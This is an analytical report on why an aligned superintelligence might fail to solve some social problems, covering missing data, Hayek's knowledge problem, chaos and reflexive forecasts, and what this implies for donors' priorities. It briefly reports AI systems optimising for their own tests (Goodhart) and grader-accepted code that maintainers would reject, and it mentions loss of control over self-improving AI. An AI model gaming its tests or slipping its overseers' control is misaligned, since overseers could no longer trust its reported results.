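# Which social problems superintelligence might fail to solve, and what that implies for priorities

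## What it means for a problem to resist superintelligence

Superintelligence usually means artificial intelligence (AI) that would far exceed the best human minds at nearly every cognitive task. Many people expect it to cure diseases, end poverty and settle political conflicts. Some of them conclude that donors and workers should leave those causes now, because machines will soon do the work better. Whether that follows depends on which problems greater intelligence would solve, which it wouldn't, and why.

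The question has divided effective altruism, a movement that tries to find where money and working time do the most good. William MacAskill, one of its founders, wrote in *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* (2025) that some people now see the movement as a legacy of the years before rapid AI progress, while others want it to return to global health and animal welfare. He argued for a wider mission of making the whole transition to advanced AI go well.

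### The argument in premises

A plain statement of the case for leaving comes from Cody Albert (2025), in *AI can solve all EA problems, so why keep focusing on them?*, a post on the movement's online forum. Albert asks why people who expect superintelligence still spend time and money on "issues that will likely all be solved by AI", provided that the AI shares human values. The post names global health and development, pandemics and animal welfare among them. Set out in steps, the reasoning runs:

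1. Superintelligence will arrive soon, and it will be aligned.
2. An aligned superintelligence will solve the problems that donors now pay people to work on.
3. Work on a problem is largely wasted if AI will soon solve that problem anyway.
4. Therefore work on these problems now is largely wasted.

Many AI developers accept the timing in premise 1. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024) that what he calls powerful AI could come as early as 2026, though it might take much longer. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, has since written that "superintelligence is arriving", in a post that Common Dreams covered in *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. Both men sell the technology, but the rest of the argument can fail even if their forecasts are right.

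Premise 2 has a long history. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Nick Bostrom predicted in 2003 that superintelligence would bring "explosive progress in all scientific and technological fields". Elon Musk went further in an interview reported by Soha in *Tỷ phú Elon Musk khẳng định AI sẽ bùng nổ*, saying that superintelligence will more than meet every human need and that everyone will have better health care than the best that exists today. Moving from Bostrom's claim about science and technology to Musk's claim about human welfare requires a separate argument.

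Albert leaves premise 3 unstated, and it is false as a general rule. A child saved from dying of malaria by a bed net this year keeps that benefit even if an AI-designed vaccine ends the disease five years later. The premise is far more plausible for work whose benefits come late, such as a research programme meant to deliver a drug in twenty years. The argument therefore needs to include a date and the kind of work it applies to.

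### Superintelligence, alignment and social problems

Most definitions of superintelligence compare the machine with people. IEEE's *hyper intelligence*, an entry in an engineering reference work, gives the common definition, a system that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. "Virtually all" excludes a chess program, however strong. The term can cover one system or a large number working together.

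This definition covers cognitive tasks, not problems in general, and the difference matters. The online essay *The hard problems for superintelligence* defines intelligence as the ability to solve problems, which it admits is an oversimplification. Taken literally, that would make a superintelligence able to solve vastly more problems by definition. If superintelligence means only superhuman thinking, it remains an open question how much that thinking would help with malaria or a border dispute. The technology writer Kevin Kelly (2017) objected that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" means nothing. A task-by-task definition avoids most of that difficulty because it requires no single scale, only that the machine do better than humans at nearly every task on the list.

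Amodei's definition of "powerful AI" sets a somewhat lower bar and is more concrete. Such a system is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields. It has no body, but it can use a computer as a remote worker does, carry out tasks that last hours or weeks, and direct laboratory equipment, robots and people. Millions of copies run at once, each at perhaps 10 to 100 times human speed. Amodei calls this "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", and he kept the same definition in a later essay on the risks, *The Adolescence of Technology*. Much of the writing about the limits of superintelligence is about systems of this kind. A limit that holds for them might not hold for a far more capable system, so the argument for each limit has to work even if the machine is much smarter than people.

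An AI is aligned if it acts as its legitimate overseers intend and respects law and consent. People disagree about whether the intentions that count should be those of the company that built the system, a government, or everyone. Nobody knows whether the first superintelligence will be aligned, and Wang warned in a post that people may lose control of AI that improves itself without constraint. But when asking which problems resist superintelligence, it is best to assume that alignment succeeds. This gives Albert's argument its most favourable conditions, and any problem that still resists must do so for a reason other than the machine's bad aims. A misaligned system raises the different question of whether people would survive and keep control of their affairs, and some people treat that danger as a separate reason to drop other causes.

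In this report, a social problem is a condition that harms many people or animals and that people could change by acting together. Malaria, poverty, factory farming, climate change and war all qualify. Solving one means bringing about a better condition, which takes more than designing it. allAfrica's newspaper column *What If the Doomers Are Wrong and Ai Solves Everything?* argues that an AI can discover a cancer drug, but "it cannot make the drug appear in a clinic in Soweto".

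### Four meanings of "cannot solve"

That "cannot" is ambiguous. An AI that places orders, directs staff and plans transport could do much to get a drug to Soweto. If the drug still doesn't arrive, the cause might be a law of nature, a long wait, someone's refusal, or a dispute over who should get it first. Each calls for a different response.

Some tasks are impossible for any mind. If the last speaker of a language has died and no recording, text or related language survives, even a superintelligence would have no evidence from which to reconstruct it. Neither waiting for better AI nor funding a reconstruction would help. Money does more good if it goes to recording languages that still have a few elderly speakers, which has to happen while they are alive.

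Other tasks are possible but slow. A trial of whether a drug taken at fifty prevents dementia at seventy takes about twenty years, unless researchers find an early sign in the blood that can stand in for the disease. Superintelligence may well help solve this problem eventually, but people who become ill in the meantime need care, and a trial that starts today will finish sooner than one that starts after superintelligence arrives. The value of working on such problems now depends on how long people would otherwise wait for a solution.

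A problem may also have a solution that an aligned system would refuse to carry out. A superintelligence with enough power could raise measles vaccination to 100 per cent by having officials take children from parents who say no. Consent and law stand in the way, but parents may change their minds, or a legislature may make the vaccine compulsory, so the remaining work is persuasion and law reform. A dictator's AI might even solve this problem where an equally intelligent AI in a democracy would not.

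Finally, the parties to a dispute may not agree on what would count as success. For example, two communities might hold the same hill sacred and each want it only for its own rites, even though they agree on every fact of its history. Philosophers would call this a value disagreement, meaning a dispute that would remain if all parties agreed on every fact. A more capable system could efficiently carry out a partition, a timetable or a handover to one side, but its capability would not determine which plan to choose. The communities need a way of deciding that both will accept, and if they lack one, a powerful AI controlled by either side may make matters worse.

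*The hard problems for superintelligence* lists four kinds of problem: coordinating countries, changing habits, changing values and redistributing privileges. The list is based on examples, not tests, but none of the four is strictly impossible to solve. They resist solution because people will not agree, will not change or will not give something up. The essay concedes that an AI with superhuman powers of persuasion might make progress even on these, in ways that "could be deeply unsafe". A definition of "aligned" therefore has to include how much persuasion is compatible with consent. For example, if an aligned AI may argue with smokers but may not manipulate them, some will keep smoking.

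### Marginal returns to intelligence

Problems can fall anywhere between being solved at once and never being solved, and Amodei borrowed a concept from economics to measure this range. Economists ask how much extra output a little more labour or capital would bring if everything else stayed the same. For example, an air force that has run out of planes gains little from more pilots. Similarly, the marginal returns to intelligence are how much more of a problem gets solved, and how much sooner, when people apply more intelligence and all else stays fixed. Where these returns are low, the scarcity of some other input limits how fast or how far progress can go.

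Kelly had made the sceptical case in 2008 in *Thinkism*, a post on his blog, The Technium. "Thinkism" is his word for the belief that thinking about a problem smartly enough will solve it. He was criticising a scenario in which a new AI works out artificial proteins within hours, orders them by email and has nanotechnology in two days. Kelly replied that no intelligence could work out how the human body functions by reading the existing literature and thinking about it. That requires experiments, and experiments on living things take calendar time. Without a collider, he argued, physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would "know nothing new". Kelly did not deny that such an AI would speed up science. His argument was about pace, and it is much stronger against instant solutions than against solutions within a generation.

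Amodei expects the effect of superintelligence to fall between two extremes and to vary from field to field. At one extreme, it would transform the world in seconds or days, which he thinks ignores the time needed to build hardware and run experiments. At the other, data and social obstacles already limit progress so tightly that better minds would add very little. He finds this equally implausible because he can think of hundreds of scientific and even social problems on which a large group of very able people would make fast progress, especially if they could act as well as analyse.

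He describes five factors that limit what intelligence can achieve or that it needs alongside it. The first is the speed of the outside world. Cells grow, animals age and people answer messages at their own rates, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones, so a large project may have a minimum duration that no intelligence can reduce. The second is the need for data. Particle physicists have plenty of ingenious theories but too few measurements to choose between them. The third is intrinsic complexity, which includes chaotic systems, where small errors grow exponentially. The standard example is three bodies moving under one another's gravity. Even an enormously more powerful computer could forecast their paths only slightly further ahead.

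The remaining two factors are human constraints and physical laws. For Amodei, human constraints include everything an AI could not do without breaking laws, harming people or disrupting society, as well as habits and the conduct of governments. He gives nuclear power and supersonic flight as examples of technologies that worked but that regulation or misplaced fear held back. Physical laws are the hardest limit. Nothing travels faster than light, and erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy.

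Amodei argues that intelligence would at first run into all these bottlenecks but would increasingly find ways around them, except where physical laws are the limit. An AI might devise a laboratory method that replaces a slow animal experiment, help build the bigger accelerator that supplies the missing data, or improve the system of clinical trials. He therefore expects an aligned AI to defeat most diseases within five to ten years. The examples are plausible, but they show only that some constraints can be bypassed, and Amodei himself says the key question is how fast it all happens and in what order.

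His list also has no separate category for disagreement about ends. He describes constraints from humans as obstacles to goals whose worth is clear. Near the end of the essay he is optimistic about goals too, because he thinks simple intuitions about fairness, cooperation and autonomy lead towards democracy and the rule of law if people follow them through. But the two communities on the hill could share all those intuitions and still want the same ground. He also grants that his vision embodies political choices that not everyone will accept.

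The economist Benjamin Jones (2025) formally models marginal returns to intelligence in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*. In his model, research consists of many tasks, and the rate of progress depends on an average of what each task produces. With an ordinary average, endless improvement in one task raises the total without limit. With a harmonic mean, the weakest tasks hold the total down. For example, if two equally weighted tasks both start at 1 and one improves without end, the mean never rises above 2. Jones cites estimates across hundreds of fields that put the typical field close to the harmonic case, although they come from differences between human researchers, not machines.

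Let *s* be the share of research spending that goes to inputs other than labour, such as machines. This share is roughly one third in statistics from the United States and other rich countries. Under the harmonic mean, infinite productivity at everything those inputs do would multiply the rate of progress by 1/(1 − *s*)², or 2.25. One factor of 1/(1 − *s*) arises because laboratories can move money to the remaining tasks, and the other because the work those inputs do no longer lowers the average. If AI can do only half of that non-labour work, the multiplier drops to 1.44.

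Those low ceilings apply to an AI that takes over no human tasks. A superintelligence would do nearly all the thinking in a laboratory, which would raise the ceiling steeply. Progress could be at most 4 times as fast if infinitely productive machines did a quarter of the tasks that people now perform, and at most 225 times as fast if they did nine tenths. Jones therefore expects enormous gains in pure mathematics and software design, where nearly all the work is cognitive, and perhaps modest ones in drug development and particle physics, where experiments are a large part of it. The model takes the list of tasks as given, so it can't be used to test Amodei's claim that a clever enough method makes some tasks unnecessary. It also covers only discovery, not whether a discovery reaches the clinic in Soweto.

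### How donors compare causes

Returns to intelligence measure what a better mind would add, but a donor wants to know what more money would add. Cause prioritisation, which compares problem areas for this purpose, usually relies on three measures. Scale is the amount of harm that would end if the problem went away. Neglectedness is how little money and labour the problem already receives. An extra million dollars raises the effort by a tenth if the world already spends ten million, but by a thousandth if it spends a billion. Tractability, or solvability, is the share of the remaining problem that people could expect to solve by doubling the effort. Sadoff's *Artificial Intelligence as an Effective Altruism Cause Area* takes this definition from the careers charity 80,000 Hours. Multiplying the three measures gives an estimate of how much good an extra dollar does. A forecast of superintelligence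 can change all three, because superintelligence may shorten the time the harm lasts, add an enormous supply of machine labour to the effort, and change how much of the problem human work can still solve.

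## Problems for which the needed data do not exist

Donors need to know which programmes work to estimate how much good an extra dollar does, but for many social problems nobody has the evidence. A superintelligence might find the answer in records that people have overlooked or misread, but better reasoning won't reveal an answer that the records don't contain.

If two theories give the same probability to every observation anyone has made, those observations can't change the odds between them. Under Bayes' rule, the odds after the evidence equal the odds before it, multiplied by the ratio of the probabilities that the two theories gave to that evidence, and here that ratio is exactly 1. A machine with unlimited computing power would get the same result. Only a new observation to which the theories give different probabilities could change the odds.

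Intelligence still matters, because people often miss conclusions that their existing evidence supports. In 1915, Albert Einstein showed that general relativity explains why Mercury's orbit shifts slightly more than Newton's theory predicts, a discrepancy astronomers had known about for about half a century. A superintelligence would probably find many such explanations quickly. But where competing theories fit all the existing data equally well, it could at most work out which new observation would distinguish between them.

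### Why more data may not reveal a cause

Suppose a government offers job training to 1,000 unemployed people. Half of them enrol, and 60 per cent of those find work within a year, against 40 per cent of the rest. Perhaps the training raises everybody's chances by 20 percentage points. Or perhaps it is useless, and the people who enrolled were more determined, so 60 per cent of them would have found work anyway. Both explanations fit the records equally well. Determination is a possible confounder, meaning something that affects both who enrols and who finds work.

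In statistics, data identify an effect if the data and some stated assumptions together leave only one possible value for it. These records don't identify the effect of the training, because nobody knows how the enrolled half would have fared without it, or the other half with it. Depending on those unknown outcomes, the average effect could be anywhere from minus 40 to plus 60 percentage points. Records on another million people who chose for themselves whether to enroll would make the two percentages more precise but wouldn't narrow that range.

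Biology also lacks some of the data it needs. Amodei, a former biologist, writes that the problem is the quality of the data more than the quantity, because few measurements isolate one effect from "the other 10,000 confounding things" going on in a cell or a body.

The usual remedy is for the government to allot training places by lottery, so that winners and losers differ in determination only by chance. If the training works as well as the first account claims, the winners' employment rate will be about 20 percentage points higher than the losers'. If determination explains everything, the two groups will find jobs at about the same rate. Even a superintelligence could not work out the lottery's result from the old records, but an ordinary civil servant could get it by running the lottery.

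### What a trial of every country could detect

A lottery needs enough participants because the averages of two groups will always differ a little by chance. Researchers usually accept a 5 per cent risk of reporting an effect that doesn't exist, and they want an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real one. To meet these standards, a trial with two equal groups needs about 2(1.96 + 0.84)²σ²/δ² units in each group, or roughly 16σ²/δ². Here σ is the standard deviation of the outcome, a measure of how much the units ordinarily vary, and δ is the true effect of the policy. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 are the points on the normal curve that correspond to the 5 per cent risk and the 80 per cent chance.

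If an authority could randomly assign all 195 or so countries to two groups, each group would have about 97 members, and solving the formula for δ gives a smallest detectable effect of about 0.4 standard deviations. If average growth over thirty years has a standard deviation of two percentage points across countries, the trial could reliably detect a policy that adds 0.8 points a year. A policy that adds half a point would leave a country about 16 per cent richer after thirty years, but the trial would fail to detect it more often than not. Detecting an effect of 0.1 standard deviations would take 3,200 countries.

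Better analysis can make such a trial much more precise. Researchers can measure some causes of growth before the trial starts, such as a country's income, age structure and schooling, and use these covariates to predict how fast each country would have grown without the policy. They then compare only the growth that the prediction leaves unexplained. If the covariates explain 90 per cent of the variance, the remaining standard deviation is √0.1, or about 0.32, of the original. The smallest detectable effect drops from 0.4 to about 0.13, as if the world had ten times as many countries, and researchers would detect the effect of the half-point growth policy almost every time.

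Detecting an effect of 0.05 standard deviations would require covariates that explain about 98.5 per cent of the variance, and some of the variation between countries may be impossible for anyone to predict. The calculation is also generous in assuming that every government follows its random assignment and that one country's policy doesn't affect its neighbours through trade or migration.

Most programmes can be tested on units smaller than a country. Researchers can randomise bed nets across villages or tutoring across schools, and the world has many thousands of both. The shortage of units matters for policies that a whole country must adopt, such as a currency or a constitution. It is worst for policies that bind the entire world, such as a global treaty, because there is no comparison group.

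### Hayek and the socialist calculation debate

Other facts are known to people on the spot but not to any central authority. The economist Friedrich Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, argued that this is the usual state of an economy. He wrote that no single mind ever has all the facts about resources and wants, and that if one did, finding the best use of those resources would be a matter of pure logic. A shipper knows which steamer will sail half empty next week, and an estate agent knows which house is about to come up for sale. National statistics leave out such details because statisticians have to group together things that differ in place and quality.

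Hayek argued that economies cope through the price system. If a source of tin disappears, the price rises, and tens of thousands of users economise on tin or switch to substitutes, though hardly any of them know what happened. They need to know only that tin has become more expensive relative to other things.

Hayek was taking part in the socialist calculation debate. Ludwig von Mises had argued in 1920 that without private ownership of the means of production, there would be no market prices for machines and other capital goods, so planners could not allocate them efficiently. In the 1930s and early 1940s, Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner answered that a planning board with enough information could set the prices itself. Hayek replied that the board would never have that information.

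Martinelli (2024), in *An Agent-Based Approach to the Limits of Economic Planning*, holds that neither Mises nor Hayek conclusively showed planning to be impossible in principle, which is one reason why powerful AI has reopened the debate. Amodei is "somewhat skeptical" that even the AI he imagines could plan an economy. He suspects that an economy resembles a chaotic system and that people have to manage it mostly in a decentralised way. Even if AI could plan an economy, he doesn't think governments should hand over their economic policy. The AI company Thinking Machines is also sceptical, and called productive knowledge "tacit, local, fleeting, and held privately" in a statement that the blogger DBx (2026) quoted from the Wall Street Journal.

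How far AI weakens the argument depends on why the planner lacks the knowledge. If it is scattered, tills, phones and sensors can collect it. If it is tacit, meaning that people can't put it into words, a machine might still learn it by watching them work. (Later writers brought the word "tacit" to Hayek's argument.) But a machine can't collect knowledge that doesn't exist yet. A cook may have no settled view of what a new kind of stove is worth to her until she sees one in a shop with a price on it. The economist Daron Acemoglu (2023) reads Hayek as concerned with the creation of information as much as its use, and concludes that even an all-powerful language model couldn't deal with it.

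*AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) gives the most developed reply. It models a headquarters and local managers, who might each run a café. Each manager knows things about her neighbourhood that make the café's ovens worth having. As long as she can't hand that knowledge over to headquarters, total output is higher if she also owns the ovens, because ownership gives her more reason to keep learning. This result restates Hayek's conclusion in terms of property rights.

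AI changes the result by turning what she knows into a record that headquarters can own. The outcome then depends largely on how much the cafés gain from joint direction. Suppose joint direction multiplies the productivity of effort by λ, and a manager's effort is α times as productive when she works alone as when she works with headquarters. With two managers, central ownership is sure to produce more if λ is greater than 1 + 3α. If α is one half, that means joint direction makes effort more than 2.5 times as productive. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also consider a headquarters that is too busy to process every café's information. With a hundred cafés and the same α, the threshold for λ is about 15 if headquarters can handle ten of them, but only about 1.5 if it can handle all of them.

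They find early signs of this shift in American retailing. In the 1980s a computer system at Mrs. Fields Cookies told each shop when to mix dough and when to hand out free samples. Walmart linked its stores to headquarters by satellite from 1987, and decisions about what each store stocked moved from store managers to central managers. Between 1977 and 2007, single-shop businesses' share of retail sales and employment fell from about half to a third.

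Walmart is good evidence that large firms can gather local knowledge, but weak evidence that a planner could do without markets. It learns what its customers want by recording what they buy at prices they are free to refuse, and it buys from suppliers who have competitors. A planner who abolished those choices would lose the records they produce. *AI, Central Planning, and Hayek's Knowledge Problem* (Zou, 2025) similarly argues that AI planning works best inside a competitive system guided by prices, and that planners need truthful reports. A factory manager who wants an easy target, for instance, has a reason to understate what the factory can produce.

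In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, a published comment on the chapter, Avi Goldfarb questions even the prediction about firms. He argues that headquarters holds much tacit knowledge, about marketing or supply chains, and that AI could give it to a café owner, who would then no longer need the franchise. He also has "quibbles" with drawing conclusions about Hayek and socialism from a model of firms.

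Brynjolfsson and Hitzig concede that rare cases and unusual preferences may stay hard for machines to learn. They answer that such objections depend on people remaining better than AI at something, which contradicts the premise of the volume they were writing for. The same reply appears in slides of the same title by Hitzig and Brynjolfsson (2025), which list OpenAI among Hitzig's affiliations. The reply works for skills such as diagnosing rare diseases, but not for the cook and her stove, because a machine could reason better than any human and still have no data on a preference she hasn't formed yet.

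But that gap is a weaker reason to doubt superintelligence than it might seem, because an aligned system would not need to abolish markets. It could leave prices alone, give poor households money and let them decide what to buy, or test new products in a few towns first. Hayek's argument gives us reason to expect that even a superintelligence would work through prices or something like them, but little reason to expect poverty to persist. Missing information also doesn't explain every disaster of central planning. As Acemoglu points out, Stalin had enough information during the famine that killed five million Ukrainians in the early 1930s, and he used it to extract grain.

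### Can AI become capable without practice?

Tom Reed's *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026) applies Hayek's idea to an earlier stage, the making of superintelligence itself. Reed argues that an AI improving itself in isolation inside a data centre would get better and better at its own tests, then fail outside. Many people expect such an AI to become superhuman at everything once it can do AI research, but he thinks it would only appear to. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target.

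He starts from the claim that nobody gets good at most things without practice. As evidence, he cites current AI's uneven abilities and how companies extend them. Mechanize, a firm that builds training exercises for AI, describes an engineer spending a week on an exercise that corrects one observed failure. This is fair evidence of how developers worked in early 2026 but weaker evidence of what a better learner would need. Practice at one task often carries over to another, as when a diplomat new to Yemen draws on experience of negotiating elsewhere.

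Reed next claims that AI companies lack the data for their models to practise most tasks. Programming is an exception, because programmers have left a vast public record of their work on the code-sharing site GitHub. For most other jobs, he says, the internet offers descriptions and advice instead, and learning from those is like learning chess from commentary without seeing any games. He admits that this is "partly a guess". The claim is convincing for his example of choosing which of several drone designs would most help Ukraine, but less so for office work, where companies can pay people to record what they do.

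Reed argues that even an enormous gain in how much an AI learns from each example is worthless if it has no relevant data. That is true, but there is usually some relevant data. Data on other aircraft, on materials and on radio jamming all bear on drones to some degree. How much they help again depends on how much of what the AI learns from them carries over to drones, so Reed's argument adds little to the claim about practice.

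The other way to get around missing data is simulation, to which Reed has two objections. The first is that a system can't tell whether it is improving at a task unless it can check against the real thing. In software, for example, he reports that the human maintainers of code projects would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on a well-known programming test. The second, which comes from Hayek, is that whoever writes a simulation of a market doesn't know the preferences of the people in it.

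Both objections are strong where success depends on how people react, but they fail where someone can write down the rules. The chess program AlphaZero became superhuman by playing against itself, because the rules alone determine who has won. Reed's example falls between these cases. He prepares for weeks to play Twilight Imperium, a twelve-hour board game, and his plans fail early on. A machine could play that game against copies of itself millions of times. This practice would make it much better than the novice he describes, but it wouldn't reveal how Reed's friends play.

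Reed therefore concludes that AI will become superhuman in most fields only if it works in them or if AI companies rebuild parts of the economy for themselves. He considers the objection that an AI might leave the data centre already superb at learning on the job. He answers that this ability could develop only through work on a broad range of real problems, as it did in human evolution. But human evolution seems to support the objection better than it supports his answer. The human brain evolved among foragers, yet people have learned particle physics and company law without any further evolution aimed at either.

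Reed has probably shown that contact with the world matters for many skills, but probably not that acquiring them must be slow. Millions of copies could practise in parallel and share what they learn. His argument is also about the arrival of superintelligence, which he doesn't consider impossible, and it leaves open what superintelligence could do afterwards. If he is right, the false premise in Albert's argument is that superintelligence is coming soon. That would be a reason to keep funding work on malaria and poverty for longer.

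### What better experiments can supply

Amodei argues that the AI he has in mind would do all of a biologist's work, including running experiments and inventing instruments. He is answering sceptics, who often say that AI can analyse biological data but can't produce more of it or improve its quality. He estimates that more than half of all progress in biology comes from about one major discovery a year, often a new way to measure or alter living things, and that better researchers could make such discoveries ten times as often. One of his examples is CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system. Biologists had known of it since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes.

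The same reply applies to much of social policy. A superintelligence could search the administrative records of every willing government for natural experiments, in which circumstances happen to divide people almost as a lottery would. For example, if a training programme accepts everyone who scores 50 or more on a test, applicants who scored 49 and 50 are nearly alike except that one group got in. Comparing them removes most of the confounding, although the result holds only for people near the cut-off. Where no natural experiment exists, the system could design a trial that moves participants towards the better option as results come in, or build a cheap sensor that measures air pollution in every home instead of once per city. These methods would probably answer a large share of the questions that people now regard as hopeless for lack of data.

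They help least where the needed experiment would be unethical. No decent researcher would assign infants to neglect in order to measure the effects, and an aligned AI would refuse too. It would also refuse to deny a control group a treatment already supported by strong evidence, even if doing so would settle how large the benefit is. Asking for volunteers solves the problem of consent, but people who volunteer may differ from those who don't, as in the job training example.

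One-off events lack a different kind of data: comparable cases. The Cold War ended without a nuclear exchange, and historians still disagree about how much of that was due to deterrence and how much to luck. A superintelligence could read every archive and correct many errors about what leaders knew and intended. But it could not rerun the period without nuclear weapons, so its estimate of deterrence's effect would depend heavily on assumptions that other careful analysts might reject.

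Some outcomes take decades to observe. If a nursery programme for four-year-olds aims to raise their earnings at fifty, a direct test takes 46 years. As with the dementia drug, researchers could use an early sign instead, such as reading ability at eight. But to know how well reading at eight predicts earnings at fifty, they need data on people who have already reached fifty, and those people spent their working lives in an economy without superintelligence. The link may not hold for children who grow up with superintelligence.

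## Social outcomes that cannot be predicted

Complete records of the past and present would still leave much of the future uncertain. In 1814 the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace wrote that nothing would be uncertain to an intelligence that knew every force in nature and the state of every object. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, reply that no real intelligence could come close, because every measurement has some error, and in some systems even a tiny error soon ruins the forecast.

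### How fast small errors grow

These are the chaotic systems that Amodei counts among the limits on intelligence. Mathematicians call the exponential growth of small errors in them sensitive dependence on initial conditions. If a measurement has an error of δ₀ at the start, the forecast is wrong by about δ₀e^(λt) after time t, where λ is the rate at which the system amplifies errors. The forecast stays useful until the error reaches some size Δ that the user can't tolerate. Setting δ₀e^(λt) equal to Δ and solving for t gives the prediction horizon:

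t = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ₀)

Better measurement makes δ₀ smaller, but the horizon grows only with the logarithm of the improvement. For example, if errors grow tenfold every week, an instrument ten times as precise extends the forecast by one week, and an instrument ten billion times as precise extends it by ten weeks.

In work for AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, Jeffrey Heninger analyzed a pinball that rolls without friction between three round disks. Each disk has a radius R of 2 cm and is at least L = 5 cm from the next. If the ball is off course by a small distance d, it hits the curved surface of a disk at an angle that is wrong by at least d/R. Its direction after the bounce is wrong by twice that angle, so when it reaches the next disk it is off course by at least 2Ld/R, or 5d.

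An error the width of an atom, 10⁻¹⁰ metres, therefore grows to 10⁻¹⁰ × 5¹² metres after 12 bounces, which is 2.4 cm. That is more than the radius of a disk, so a ball predicted to hit the middle of a disk may miss it. A player who knows the ball's position to the nearest millimetre can predict about two bounces. Improving that precision ten-million-fold, to an atom's width, adds only about ten more bounces (ln(10⁷)/ln 5). Quantum mechanics rules out much greater precision, so a superintelligence would face the same limit.

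Weather is chaotic too. Heninger and Johnson write that after about ten days, detailed simulations of the atmosphere are less accurate than the historical average for the place. But the averages are often predictable. Nobody can forecast whether it will rain in Mumbai on a particular day next July, but the month will almost certainly be wet. However, some chaotic systems can settle into any of several patterns, and in others the averages also drift unpredictably.

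### Are societies chaotic?

The evidence that societies behave like this is thin. AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023) finds the clearest case in road traffic, where flow rates can vary chaotically. It finds weaker evidence in financial markets, where researchers struggle to tell chaos from noise, and reports that historians still debate whether one person can have a lasting effect on history.

Aeon's *Without chaos theory social science will never understand the world* argues that chance events as small as a travel itinerary or a few clouds changed the course of a world war, and that social scientists search in vain for regular patterns. Clouds mattered on 9 August 1945, when an American crew could not see Kokura and dropped an atomic bomb on Nagasaki instead. But chaos requires small differences to keep growing, and some die out. If the bomb had fallen on Kokura, different people would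 have died, but Japan would probably still have surrendered that month.

Many facts about whole societies are easy to forecast even though individual lives are not. For example, the number of forty-year-olds in France in 2050 depends mainly on births that have already happened. A government can use that number to plan hospitals and pensions without knowing how any one person's life will go.

The Fragile Families Challenge, described by Matthew Salganik and colleagues in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020), tested how well researchers could predict individual lives. A long-running study had followed thousands of American families since the birth of a child around 2000. The organisers gave 160 teams almost 13,000 variables on 4,242 of these families, covering birth to age nine. For half the families, the teams also saw six outcomes at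 age fifteen: the child's school grades, the child's perseverance, the household's material hardship, whether the household had been evicted, whether the main caregiver had lost a job, and whether the main caregiver had taken job training. The teams trained their models on this half, and the organisers scored the models on families whose outcomes no team had seen.

The models were scored by R², the share of the variation between families that a model predicts. Guessing the average for every family scores about 0, and a perfect forecast scores 1. The best models scored about 0.2 on hardship and grades and about 0.05 on the other four outcomes. At an R² of 0.05, the typical error is only about 2.5 per cent smaller than it is when guessing the average. A simple model with four variables did almost as well as the best entries.

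These scores are strong evidence that a rich survey and the machine learning of the time could not predict which families would get into trouble. The teams tended to make wrong predictions about the same families regardless of method, so the survey probably lacked the information that mattered. But the result doesn't establish a limit for all data and methods. About 2,100 families are few from which to learn the effects of 13,000 variables. The survey also ended six years before the outcomes, so it could not include events such as a landlord's decision to sell the building when the child was fourteen. Bank records up to the month before an eviction might predict it much better, though nobody knows by how much.

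### When people react to the forecast

Even a system without chaos can be hard to predict if people respond to predictions about it, which social scientists call reflexivity. Carrying an umbrella won't stop the rain, as Brenner (2026) notes in *Myth of the AI Oracle*, but governments adjust to one another's moves.

Suppose an AI publishes a probability p that a bank will fail, and a higher p makes the regulator more likely to rescue it. The true probability of failure might then be 0.8 − 0.6p. If the AI publishes 0.8, the true probability drops to 0.32 and the forecast is wrong, but if it publishes 0.5, the true probability is also 0.5. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed in 1954 that a public forecast can account for people's reactions in this way, as long as the forecaster knows what those reactions will be and they change smoothly with the forecast.

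Depositors might also react to a forecast of a bank's failure by withdrawing their money, which makes a failure more likely. Either a 5 per cent or a 95 per cent forecast could then prove accurate, because depositors would respond to each in a way that made it so. A superintelligence that cares only about accuracy would have no reason to prefer either, but an aligned one would publish the lower figure, influencing the outcome as well as predicting it.

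Opponents are harder to predict because they want the forecast to be wrong. Brenner, a former head of US counterintelligence policy, cites Pearl Harbor as an example of Handel's paradox: the riskier an attack looks, the less the defender expects it, and so the less risky it becomes. If an opponent chooses between two targets by tossing a fair coin, no forecaster, however intelligent, can guess the target in advance more than half the time. Traders also make markets harder to predict, though unintentionally. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) calls markets "anti-inductive" because people who discover a pattern in prices trade on it until it disappears.

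Brenner concludes that social and political prediction will always be less accurate than weather forecasting. This is plausible for contests between rival governments but false as a general rule, because demographers can forecast the number of French forty-year-olds decades ahead.

### Problems that take too long to compute

Some calculations would take too long even with perfect data and even if nobody changed their behaviour in response to the prediction. A driver who wants the shortest round trip through 20 towns has about 60 million billion routes to choose from, and every extra town multiplies that number. With every known method that is guaranteed to find the shortest route, the amount of computation can grow extremely fast as towns are added. Some sceptics have inferred that a much more intelligent machine would do only slightly better than people on hard problems, and that the difference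 would hardly matter.

Gwern Branwen's *Complexity no Bar to AI* argues against both steps. Results about computational hardness usually concern the worst case and the exact best answer, while most users need a good answer to an ordinary case. By 2007, programmers had found a route through 1.9 million cities at most 0.05 per cent longer than the shortest possible. Users can also change the problem, as warehouse owners do when they paint lines on the floor to guide robots with poor vision.

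Branwen adds that a modest advantage can have large effects, especially when it accumulates. Judging by their ratings, a leading chess program of 2016 would have taken about 94 per cent of the points against Magnus Carlsen at his peak. If that figure were its chance of winning each game, it would have won about 99.8 per cent of five-game matches. A delivery company with a profit margin of only a few per cent gains a great deal by saving 1 or 2 per cent on its routes.

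This reply is convincing for social problems because few of them require a perfect solution. Hospitals that arrange kidney swaps among incompatible donor-patient pairs routinely solve a matching problem that is hard in this technical sense. Approximation helps less with chaos, because an almost perfect measurement of the pinball still gives a useless forecast of its thirteenth bounce.

### How well AI forecasts events

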